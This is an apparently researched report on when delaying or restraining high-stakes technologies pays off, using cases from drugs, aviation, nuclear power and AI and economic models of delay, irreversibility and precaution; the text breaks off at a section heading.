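# When restraint and built-in friction pay off in developing high-stakes technologies: evidence from medicines, aviation, nuclear power, biotechnology and AI

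## What restraint and friction are, and how to tell whether they paid

In technology policy, restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up developing or releasing a technology when one could go ahead now. Friction is a step deliberately added to a system to make an action slower or harder, such as a second signature, a waiting period or a physical lock. Regulators of medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and genetic engineering have relied on both for decades. In AI the subject became pressing in 2026, when leading developers began to argue for pacing, which means slowing advances in AI capabilities, but not stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that slower progress could give researchers another year or two for safety research and testing, as Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

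People disagree about what restraint achieves. Some see it as ordinary risk management, some see it as obstruction that leads to deaths, and others want friction only at irreversible steps. Much of the disagreement is about how often a delay reveals a flaw, how much harm the flaw would have done, and how much was lost by waiting.

### The main forms, from mildest to most severe

- A check on a single action holds up one act and leaves the rest of the work alone. Launching a US land-based nuclear missile takes at least two officers, who must turn their keys together.
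- A testing gate is a point at which work may not go on until the developer has supplied stated evidence. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until its trials have satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds the same arrangement in nuclear energy, aviation and food: developers must show that a product is suitably safe, usually by testing it for conditions fixed beforehand.
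- Staged release gives a technology first to few users, or for limited uses, and widens access as evidence comes in. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, starting with a small version in February and reaching the full one in November. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats it as the standard example.
- Licensing makes permission a standing condition of operating. A US nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which goes on inspecting the plant and can shut it.
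- A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop to a kind of work, meant to be temporary. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms.
- Abandonment ends the work for good. The United States spent years on nuclear-powered aircraft and then dropped them, over risk and cost, according to the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in *Paths Untaken* (2022).

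The order is rough. A licence that no applicant can obtain works as a ban, and a moratorium without an exit condition (a finding or date, stated in advance, that ends it) can turn into abandonment without anyone deciding on it. Staged release is unusual because it is partly a test. Some flaws show up only in use, and a small release can expose them while few people are at risk.

### Two errors, one of them hard to see

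Anyone who controls a release can go wrong by releasing something harmful or by withholding something good. Writers on drug regulation call the first a type I error and the second a type II error, terms borrowed from statistics.

The victims of a harmful release are easier to identify than the victims of a delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, illustrates this with an invented boy from Saginaw, Michigan. If a new drug's side effects kill him, reporters interview his parents and Congress holds hearings. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never learn that the drug existed. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says such patients lie in an "invisible graveyard". This difference in visibility can directly affect officials' decisions. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller,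 who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

Ordinary moral psychology has the same effect. Most people judge harm they cause as worse than harm they allow. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, a paper on vaccine information, describes the experiment that Ritov and Baron devised to measure this. Participants imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that prevents the disease but kills between 0 and 10 in every 10,000. A parent who refuses the vaccine when it would kill 5 accepts twice the risk of death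 to avoid being the one who acts. Many people have made that kind of choice in repeated experiments.

The FDA's critics add that releasing a bad drug is an error that gets corrected, because the resulting injuries, complaints and lawsuits lead to its withdrawal, whereas keeping a good drug off the market produces no signal that would prompt a correction. This seems right for most medicines, but it depends on somebody being able to recall the product. Commey's model of AI release includes a separate one-time loss for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

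The victims of delay don't always stay hidden, either. AIDS patients organised in the 1980s, and the FDA drew criticism for withholding drugs from them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen empirical studies of the agency. One of them, by Daniel Carpenter, covered 1977 to 2000 and found shorter reviews for diseases with wealthier patient groups and more media coverage. So the bias toward withholding drugs varies with who is ill and how much public attention they get. The fifteen studies provide less evidence on whether the agency strikes the right balance, since ten of them measured the speed of approval and not the quality of the decision.

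### When delay pays

Take a developer who would otherwise release now. Let p be the chance that the product has a hidden flaw, d the chance that the delay finds the flaw if there is one, L the loss if the flawed product goes out, and c the cost of delay, including the benefits of good products that arrive late or never. Suppose also that a flaw, once found, does no harm, because the developer mends it or drops the product. Then:

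```
Expected loss from releasing now:   p × L
Expected loss from delaying:        c + p × (1 − d) × L
Delay pays when the second line is smaller, that is, when p × d × L > c
```

Suppose p is 0.1, d is 1 and c is 10, with harm and benefit measured in the same unit. If L is 1,000, the delay prevents an expected loss of 100 and gives up a benefit of 10, so it is worthwhile. If L is 50, the delay prevents an expected loss of 5 and gives up the same benefit, so the developer should release. The delay breaks even when L is 100.

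If L stays at 1,000 but d is 0, the left side is zero and the pause has no benefit to offset c. The size of the threat, which is p and L, therefore cannot justify a pause by itself. This is easy to miss in public argument, where people tend to defend a pause by pointing to that threat. If p × L is 100 and c is 10, the delay is worthwhile only if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw.

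The Castle Bravo test of 1954 shows how d can be close to zero even when everyone is careful. The designers of this American thermonuclear bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people. The designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. Another six months of rechecking the same calculations would have found nothing, but spending the same six months measuring how that lithium behaves under bombardment by fast neutrons might have found the error.

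American courts have used a similar inequality since 1947. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand had to settle liability for a barge that broke from its moorings in New York harbour with nobody aboard, and sank. Under his test, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden B was smaller than the probability of injury P times the size of the loss L, or B < P × L. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* states the rule as counting only harm that the precaution would have avoided, so d is implicit in Hand's formula. Leaving it implicit matters little for a barge, since everyone knows roughly what a man on board can do, but d needs its own term for a new technology, where it is often the least certain of the four numbers.

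The cost c also has a formal counterpart. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013), a paper on decision-support software, defines the "expected cost of delayed action" as the expected value of the best action taken now minus the expected value of the best action taken later. The formula holds the evidence fixed over the wait, so it leaves out the value of anything learned during that time.

All four quantities can vary between products in the same industry. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo calculated what chance of approving an ineffective drug a regulator should accept if it weighs both that error and the error of rejecting an effective drug by the burden of the disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, they arrived at 27.9 percent, which made the conventional limit of 2.5 percent too strict. For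 prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found the same limit too lax.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality's largest omission is rivals, since it assumes that the product is delayed whenever the developer waits. Commey argues that withholding an AI model delays only those who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. In his baseline, which uses assumed numbers, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43, so restriction delays defenders longer. He does not conclude that release is better, because casual misuse and irreversible losses may outweigh the benefit to defenders.

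The inequality also assumes that the waiting period is safe, which it may not be if an earlier version is already in use. Gan values a month's pause in AI development at m × A − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained that month, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the present system for that month. If research adds no safety knowledge, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure to the present system's danger. Gan's scenario is an 18-month run of AI development, calibrated to a forecasting group's judgments rather than to measurements. In it, a month's pause is worth most at the start and becomes harmful just before month 16, when the system in use is already dangerous and little of the run remains to be made safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a different model and also finds no general guarantee that a month of delay lowers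 the danger.

The opposite mistake is to treat the present as harmless. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. If people are dying now of things the technology would prevent, c is large and grows every month.

The formula leaves out trust. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the advice of its outside committee. Forrest and colleagues count this among the controversial approvals that contributed to a documented fall in public trust in the agency. A bad release can therefore harm products that have nothing wrong with them, and a needless delay can presumably do harm too, by leading developers to treat safety rules as a formality.

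Using one total for L and one for c also hides who bears each. The developer and its future customers may bear the burden of delay while bystanders bear the loss. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* argues that courts should compare burdens and losses person by person, starting with whoever stands to lose most on each side, because many small inconveniences should not automatically outweigh one person's catastrophe.

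The inequality is also harder to apply when harm is irreversible. Waiting has option value because it keeps a choice open until more is known, and applying the inequality once does not count this value. When the loss L cannot be repaired and nobody can estimate the probability p, some regulators turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to leave a serious threat unaddressed. Critics of regulation regard the principle as a main source of needless delay.

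### Why the record is hard to read

The four numbers are hard to estimate from history because we never observe what would have happened without the restraint. Suppose a regulator holds a product for a year and finds nothing. The product may have been sound, so that p was low, or the tests may have been unable to detect a flaw, so that d was low. The regulator's records don't distinguish the two cases unless an accident later reveals the flaw. If the regulator does find a flaw and the developer fixes it, the loss never happens and nobody can measure L.

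Researchers have to rely on indirect comparisons, such as between a country that approved a drug early and one that approved it late, or between the years before and after a rule. But countries differ in more than their drug laws, and rules often arrive just after a disaster, when developers would have become more careful anyway. Regulators also put the heaviest restraint on the technologies they fear most, so a simple comparison of restrained and unrestrained technologies can make restraint look like the cause of the accidents that prompted it.

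Technologies that nobody built are harder still to assess. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember failed arms control and frightening new weapons but mostly forget projects that stopped at the design stage. When they do remember such a project, they assume in hindsight that its backers dropped it because they saw it would never work. His examples include OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network that Soviet officials cancelled, and mechanised sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Others concern rival states that held back from weapons. Maas says his working list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more study.

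That caveat matters because motives can be misjudged in either direction. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to a taste for petrol cars, which were seen as more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries of the period stored little energy for their weight, which explains much of the decline. If a technology lost out because it was worse, people gave up little by abandoning it, and the case is almost no evidence about whether people can forgo something valuable. A list compiled by looking for restraint will include some technologies that were abandoned only because they were worse.

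Physical traces are also a biased record, because some technologies leave almost none. *No True Scotland*, a newsletter essay on the history of technology, describes wooden towers that the Kushan people built near modern Peshawar in the second century, 400 to 700 feet tall by its account. Lightning burned them down, and almost nothing remains. But a companion essay, *Technically Lost*, reviews dozens of supposedly lost technologies and finds that people have recovered, matched or surpassed nearly all of them. It can count only losses that somebody remembers, a limit it acknowledges by including a category of "dark matter" losses. Even so, the gap in the record probably consists mostly of technologies that never came into use.

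Judging restraint also depends on what it could have changed. Matt Clancy, an economist who writes about innovation, suggests in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that a different history would have changed the timing, order and details of inventions but produced broadly similar technologies. If so, most restraint delays a technology rather than preventing it, and its value depends on what people did with the extra time. A count of abandoned projects can't show whether they used that time well. It also can't give a success rate for restraint, because nobody knows how many projects could have been abandoned.

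## The case that caution is strategic risk management

People who hold this view see caution as part of getting a technology to work. They argue that a developer who controls the risks is more likely to produce a usable product and keep it on the market. An early disaster can kill the inventor, bankrupt the firm, or turn the public against a product that a little more testing would have made safe.

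### Control before power

Jason Crawford's essay for The Roots of Progress, *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, offers the Wright brothers as a role model. The brothers took up flying after the German experimenter Otto Lilienthal lost control of his glider, fell and broke his neck. They decided that control was the main problem and spent years on gliders before they added an engine. Wilbur Wright reasoned that a pilot with proper control would descend slowly and land safely if the engine failed.

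The Wright brothers sometimes flew their glider like a kite from the ground, so that a crash would do little damage. When they went up in it, they stayed low, over the soft sand at Kitty Hawk. "Carelessness and overconfidence are usually more dangerous than deliberately accepted risks," Wilbur said. Their rival Samuel Langley had a head start and more money, but he put power ahead of control. His last machine crashed into the Potomac in December 1903, nine days before the Wrights' first powered flight.

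The Wrights ran a great many tests and arranged them so that a failure would do little damage. Very little of their caution consisted of waiting. In terms of the inequality set out earlier, they kept L small while they were still finding the flaws. The theory of the time was too poor for them to find the flaws by thought alone. They threw out the published tables of aerodynamic data and built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements. Dario Amodei's call for pacing in AI similarly relies on the hope that developers would spend the extra time on safety work.

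Crawford acknowledges that the Wrights did not achieve perfect safety. Orville later crashed during a demonstration and killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The brothers were also lucky that the danger of flying was obvious. X-rays were less obviously dangerous, and early technicians calibrated their machines with bare hands, which many eventually had amputated. Crawford does not claim that the Wrights' pattern transfers directly to AI or any other field.

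The Wrights' example is also limited as evidence because they would have been the first to die from their own mistakes. That gave them a stronger reason to consider the full loss than a company has when its product might injure strangers. The contrast with Langley is only a single pair of cases, and his machine could have failed for reasons unrelated to his attitude to risk.

### What waiting is worth when a step is final

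The general theory comes from environmental economics. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* examined how a planner should decide on a project that would permanently destroy something. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests.

Some invented numbers show the reasoning. Suppose a road through a forest would bring a benefit of 10 this decade and 10 the next. The standing forest is worth 5 this decade. Next decade it will turn out to be worth either 30, with probability 0.3, or nothing, which averages 9. The road looks better than the forest in both decades, so a planner who works with averages builds it now. But suppose the planner will know the forest's true value by the start of the next decade, and can then keep the forest or build the road:

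```
Build now:                                  10 + 10 = 20
Wait, but learn nothing before choosing:     5 + 10 = 15
Wait, and learn the forest's value first:    5 + (0.3 × 30) + (0.7 × 10) = 21
```

Waiting is now the best choice. The difference between the last two lines, 6, is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, the amount by which a planner undervalues waiting if he ignores what he could learn. This holds even if he isn't risk-averse, because he is only comparing averages. Waiting has this advantage because he can still build the road later, but he can't bring back the forest after building. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will take irreversible steps too often.

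Irreversible steps can still be right. If the road were worth 12 a decade, building now would yield 24 and waiting 22.4, so the planner should build. In *Quasi-Option Value*, a defence of the 1974 result against a critic, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out that Arrow and Fisher never denied this. Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as lowering the benefit of an action, and the planner then weighs that reduced benefit against the cost in the usual way.

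The second line of the example, where waiting is worth only 15, is the case already covered by the inequality, in which a delay reveals nothing and so has only downsides. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the cost-benefit analysis manual published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets the same condition. The chapter also reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Option value therefore belongs in the calculation, but it may not be large.

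Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where a government that postpones emission cuts avoids spending money it can't recover but may allow permanent warming. Similarly, a delay in releasing a drug can't be undone for patients who die before it reaches the market. Anyone who uses option value to argue against a release therefore has to show that the release would be harder to undo than the delay.

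### Why a more productive technology may call for slower adoption

The most developed version of this argument, as applied to new technologies, is a mathematical model by two MIT economists. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster and works in every sector, as AI might. It may also have hidden harms, which a "disaster" would reveal at some unknown date.

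The results depend on how they describe the disaster:

- After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage each year. The damage grows with the technology's capability, because a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands.
- Some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.
- Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. This learning goes on at the same speed however many sectors have adopted it.

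A planner who cares about everyone should then let a sector switch when

```
this year's gain from switching  >  μ × λ × η × (value lost if the sector is stuck)
```

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if the technology is harmful, and η is the chance that a sector using it cannot go back. The value in brackets covers all future years and is the output the old technology would have produced plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

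At first μ is high, so only sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch to the new technology, if any. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so more sectors should switch. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the new technology has a 20 percent initial chance of being harmful and, if it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to return to the old one, and would suffer damage of between one and five times their output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

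The second figure implies, surprisingly, that a better technology should be adopted more slowly, because faster growth makes future losses much larger. At the model's 4 percent discount rate, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year forever has a present value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the present value is 500, which makes being stuck with a harmful technology seven times as bad. Faster growth also raises the value of a safe technology, but most of that value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay at the start removes little of it.

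These results come from a model, and the 40 and 60 years shouldn't be read as advice. Part of the slowness comes from assuming that the two technologies start equally good, so early adopters gain almost nothing. With the same figures, the rule implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower-growing case, or about the first nine in the faster one. The jump from 71 to 500 depends on a growth rate just below the discount rate and on damage being permanent. If society could eventually repair a stuck sector, the jump would be much smaller.

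The finding that faster growth calls for slower adoption also requires that a disaster would do more damage than the technology adds in output. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth calls for faster adoption, though gradual adoption can still be best. A developer who uses the argument therefore has to say which kind of harm they expect, and a long list of minor harms is not enough.

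A less contested implication of the model is that companies that bear only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early, and the sectors that go first may be the wrong ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media platforms. In the model, a separate tax for each sector would correct this. If regulators can't set such taxes, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record of safe use.

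### Harms that appear only in use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied that the model's result comes from its assumption about learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns more as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm becomes visible only when people use the product, and sooner the more they use it.

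His model has two periods. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. The chance that it is harmful is 0.3. (These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out discounting.) The expected result of using it for one period is 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, so a planner who could learn nothing would not use it. But if full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and the planner can withdraw it, he has a 0.7 chance of a further benefit of 1 in the second period. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5. He should release it even though he expects a loss in the first period, because he can't find out whether it is harmful any other way.

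The answer changes again if the planner cannot withdraw the technology. The table shows Gans's results for early adoption, compared with that of a planner who cannot learn. Here, an optimist is someone who would adopt on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| | Use can be undone | Use cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm shows only in use** | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt some |
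| **Harm shows in the lab** | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists do not change |

The top right cell is the hardest case and probably the most realistic for several technologies. If expected benefit and expected damage exactly balance, the best choice in the model is to adopt at half scale. The planner learns nothing unless he adopts the technology, but if he adopts it fully, he learns everything too late to act on it.

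So the disagreement is about whether the harm can be found without releasing the product. Both sides agree that irreversibility favors caution, and Gans accepts in a later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, that AI's unintended consequences may be hard to reverse. He recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption might help society learn about misuse, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

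Economists had this argument about land development forty years earlier. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished "dependent" learning, which requires development, from "independent" learning, which can happen without it. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the Californian seabed, but a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. They thought the biologist's situation was more common when the main uncertainty was about environmental damage. They also asked how much development learning requires. If a few exploratory wells reveal nearly everything, the need to learn from use justifies drilling only those few.

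The same questions apply to new technologies, and the answers differ from one harm to the next. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for things that behave the same way in the world, such as drugs and building materials, but badly when people change their behaviour in response. A school trial might show that AI makes student work harder to assess, but not that, over some years, it gives students new ways to learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper, lists misinformation and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to judge before release. It seems much easier to test beforehand whether a model can help someone break into a computer network.

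Anything that makes a product easier to monitor and withdraw weakens the case for delay in both models. It lowers η in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and moves the decision toward the left column of Gans's table. People who favor caution can therefore ask for better monitoring and easier withdrawal as well as delay. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, argues that governments should build their capacity to govern AI now, because doing so is worthwhile whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology.

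### Precaution for catastrophes only

Both models require an estimate of the probability of disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman took theirs from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 percent, and doubled that figure to allow for lesser disasters. Someone who thinks such figures are worthless needs a decision rule that doesn't rely on them.

The strong precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposed a much narrower version, under which governments would take precautions against the worst case when the possible outcome is catastrophic. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. And risk, where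 one can state the odds, differs from uncertainty, where one cannot.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, returns to the last of these and applies it to AI, among other things. The rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows how likely each outcome is. Most people would choose B.

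Following John Rawls, Gardiner thinks the rule is sensible when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is one that people can hardly accept, and people care little about what they give up by playing safe. He adds that the threat must be credible, since otherwise people could invoke any imagined disaster to block anything.

New technologies most often fail the condition about giving up little. An experiment that might release a dangerous virus and promises a modest gain in knowledge could meet it. A drug for a fatal disease does not, and neither does an AI system that might cure several. Sunstein warns against eliminating the worst case when this would impose high costs or risks, remove large benefits or possible "miracles", or create new dangers of unknown probability. He adds that regulators can sometimes decide without knowing the odds if they know the range of possible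 outcomes. If a technology would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

With these limits, Sunstein's rule supports strong precautions in a small class of cases and leaves the rest to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so it gives little support to slowing technology in general.

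### The commercial argument

So far, this report has considered what is good for society. Advocates often add that caution is good for the company too, and they make three factual claims about this.

**Trust is an asset.** Passengers can't inspect an aircraft and patients can't audit a drug trial, so they rely on reputation. A company known for care should find it easier to sell, and its rivals can't build the same record quickly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers who document their safety work thoroughly would gain a competitive advantage. It cites aviation, where it argues that strict documentation rules for software have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. This reading of aviation is plausible, but it needs evidence from the industry's record that careful manufacturers gained customers or that careless ones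 lost them.

**Care reduces liability.** In 1932, fifteen years before the barge case, Learned Hand found the owners of two tugs at fault for not carrying working radios, although most tugs of the time had none. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues conclude from the case that a developer can't defend itself merely by doing what its competitors do, and that voluntary safety standards can acquire legal force. They also cite nuclear security research, based on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that well-documented governance can reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits and improve its access to insurance.

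The claim is weakest for the largest accidents. Since 1957 American law has capped what the nuclear industry must pay after a radiation accident, and any company can go bankrupt before paying for a catastrophe. Fear of lawsuits can also deter useful work. Gans cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of liability. But in his later model, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, liability often does better than restrictions imposed in advance. The records of medicines and nuclear power should show how often companies have paid anything close to the cost of the harm they caused.

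**One firm's accident can hurt its whole industry.** If the public can't tell one reactor operator or AI developer from another, a disaster at the most careless one may bring new rules and lost customers for all of them. A careful company then has a reason to want its competitors to be careful too. The strength of this effect varies. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded that model but let Airbus's aircraft keep flying. Nuclear power and gene therapy are better tests, because in both fields an accident at a single site raised doubts about the technology itself.

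This claim is in tension with the one about trust. A careful company profits from its reputation only if customers can tell it from careless ones, in which case it has less to fear from other companies' accidents. If they can't, the whole industry shares one reputation. Each company then bears the full cost of its own caution but shares the benefit with its competitors, so it will tend not to be cautious enough. The commercial argument then supports safety rules that bind every company, and gives a single company much less reason to hold back alone.

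## The case that caution is obstruction

Critics of caution object most to rules that bind every company. They accept that new technologies sometimes hurt people, but they argue that holding technologies back usually does more harm, and that the officials in charge have little reason to notice that harm. Some add that restraint would only give China the lead.

### Safety as a product of trial and error

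The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky supplied the theory behind this view. Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote a letter defending his earlier article, which argued that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) wrote, "Without error there is no learning." First models are rarely reliable, and later ones are safer because somebody used the first and found the faults. If people must prove something harmless before trying it, they run fewer trials, learn from fewer mistakes and leave more faults uncorrected. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

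In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky turned this into a general theory that contrasts anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain in an article for Econlib, an economics website, that anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs wealth, knowledge, energy and organisation, which are useful whatever happens.

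Wildavsky allowed for exceptions. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, the sociologist Short (1990) reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. New technologies seldom meet both conditions. Wildavsky also held that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks, which he called the rule of sacrifice. For example, individual companies fail and the economy adapts. For the same reason, he wanted a country to use many sources of energy, and in 1979 he wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry.

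The rule of sacrifice also shows the limit of trial and error, which works only if the damage stays within one part, so that the rest can survive and learn. Short points out that backups protect a system only if they fail independently, and that in large, tightly connected systems they may not. Suppose each trial of a technology carries a 1 percent chance of an error from which nobody recovers. The chance of getting through 100 trials is then about 37 percent, and the survivors will have learned nothing about the fatal error because it never happened to them.

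People also have to notice the error. Users of a chemical that causes cancer after 20 years get no useful warning before then. Short observes that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists discovered through better monitoring, often with government support.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to when trials can be small. Wildavsky wanted people to sample the unknown "in small doses", which fairly describes the Wright brothers' glider flights over sand. They disagree about technologies whose smallest useful trial may already be dangerous, or whose trials spread. An American Enterprise Institute (AEI) essay applies the rule of sacrifice to AI and concludes that open-source models are a cornerstone of safety. But nobody can recall the copies of such a model, so it's doubtful that the risk stays within one part of the system.

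### Wealth as protection

Wildavsky's second argument was that money keeps people alive by paying for better food, housing and medical care. *Richer is Safer* (Wildavsky, 1981) reported that almost every increase in wealth between 1870 and 1970 came with an increase in safety from accident and disease. In British data, people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. The Econlib article cites Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 percent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

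If that is right, an expensive safety rule can kill people by making them poorer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* takes its test from Wildavsky, that a rule must save more people than it kills. Suppose, for illustration, that a country suffers one extra death for every $20 million it loses. A rule that costs $200 million a year then has to save more than ten lives a year to save lives on balance.

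The test is reasonable, but the number it relies on is very hard to estimate. Illness causes poverty as well as resulting from it, and rich countries have sewers, vaccines and safety rules as well as high incomes. The long-term trend that Wildavsky reported is also weak evidence of how much an additional dollar of income improves safety. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety* for the *Cato Journal*, agreed that richer societies are safer on average but not that this always holds at the margin. The United States had higher infant mortality than most industrial nations, and people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. The argument is most useful against costly rules that prevent small harms, and weaker against a precaution that costs little compared with the disaster it might prevent.

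### Permission as the default

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer (2016), a policy analyst influenced by Wildavsky, turned the theory into a rule for legislators. He argues that the law should allow people to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, society can deal with problems as they appear, through lawsuits, existing law, education and changing habits, and governments that plan around the worst case prevent the best outcomes. One of his examples is the genetic testing company 23andMe, which the FDA ordered in 2013 to stop marketing health information with its $99 kit.

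Thierer accepts precaution in some cases, and says governments sensibly restrict uranium and bazookas. He would consider it for harms that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, which sounds close to Sunstein's narrow principle. But in his table of criteria he also requires that the harm be "highly probable", and treats a distant or unclear date as a reason against acting. This conflicts with the inequality, in which a large L can offset a small p. A 1 percent chance of losing 100,000 is an expected loss of 1,000, ten times the loss that justified delay in the earlier example. If regulators applied all of Thierer's criteria together, they would ignore many of the cases where precaution is most useful.

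The transhumanist philosopher Max More had gone further in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which offered a replacement for the precautionary principle that starts from the value of freedom to innovate. Econlib (2007) praised its instructions to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones and to judge technological and natural risks on the same basis. The sharpest version of the argument is in the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which lists the precautionary principle among its enemies and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". By that standard, any delay would count as killing, even one that prevented more deaths than it caused.

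All these writers rely on some remedy after the fact, and for serious injuries the usual one is a lawsuit. This fails when the damage is larger than the company. Suppose a firm worth $100 million sells a product with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a $5 million precaution would remove the danger:

```
Expected damage to society:   1% × $10 billion    = $100 million
Expected loss to the firm:    1% × $100 million   = $1 million
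Cost of the precaution:                             $5 million
```

Society gains $95 million from the precaution, but the firm saves money by skipping it. A court applying Learned Hand's test would find the firm negligent, but the victims would still collect at most a hundredth of their losses. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the amount insurers will cover, but a law requiring a firm to buy it before selling is a form of permission.

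Wildavsky disliked much of modern liability law. He thought that when courts stopped asking whether a company was at fault, they turned lawsuits into a kind of advance regulation, which wasted money on insurance and unnecessary medical tests. Katzman found this surprising, because compensation spreads the cost of accidents, which makes society more resilient. Short complained that lawsuits had not deterred companies from causing injuries that take years to appear. People who want fewer checks in advance need liability to work well, so they can't easily argue for weakening liability too.

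### Why strong precaution gives no direction

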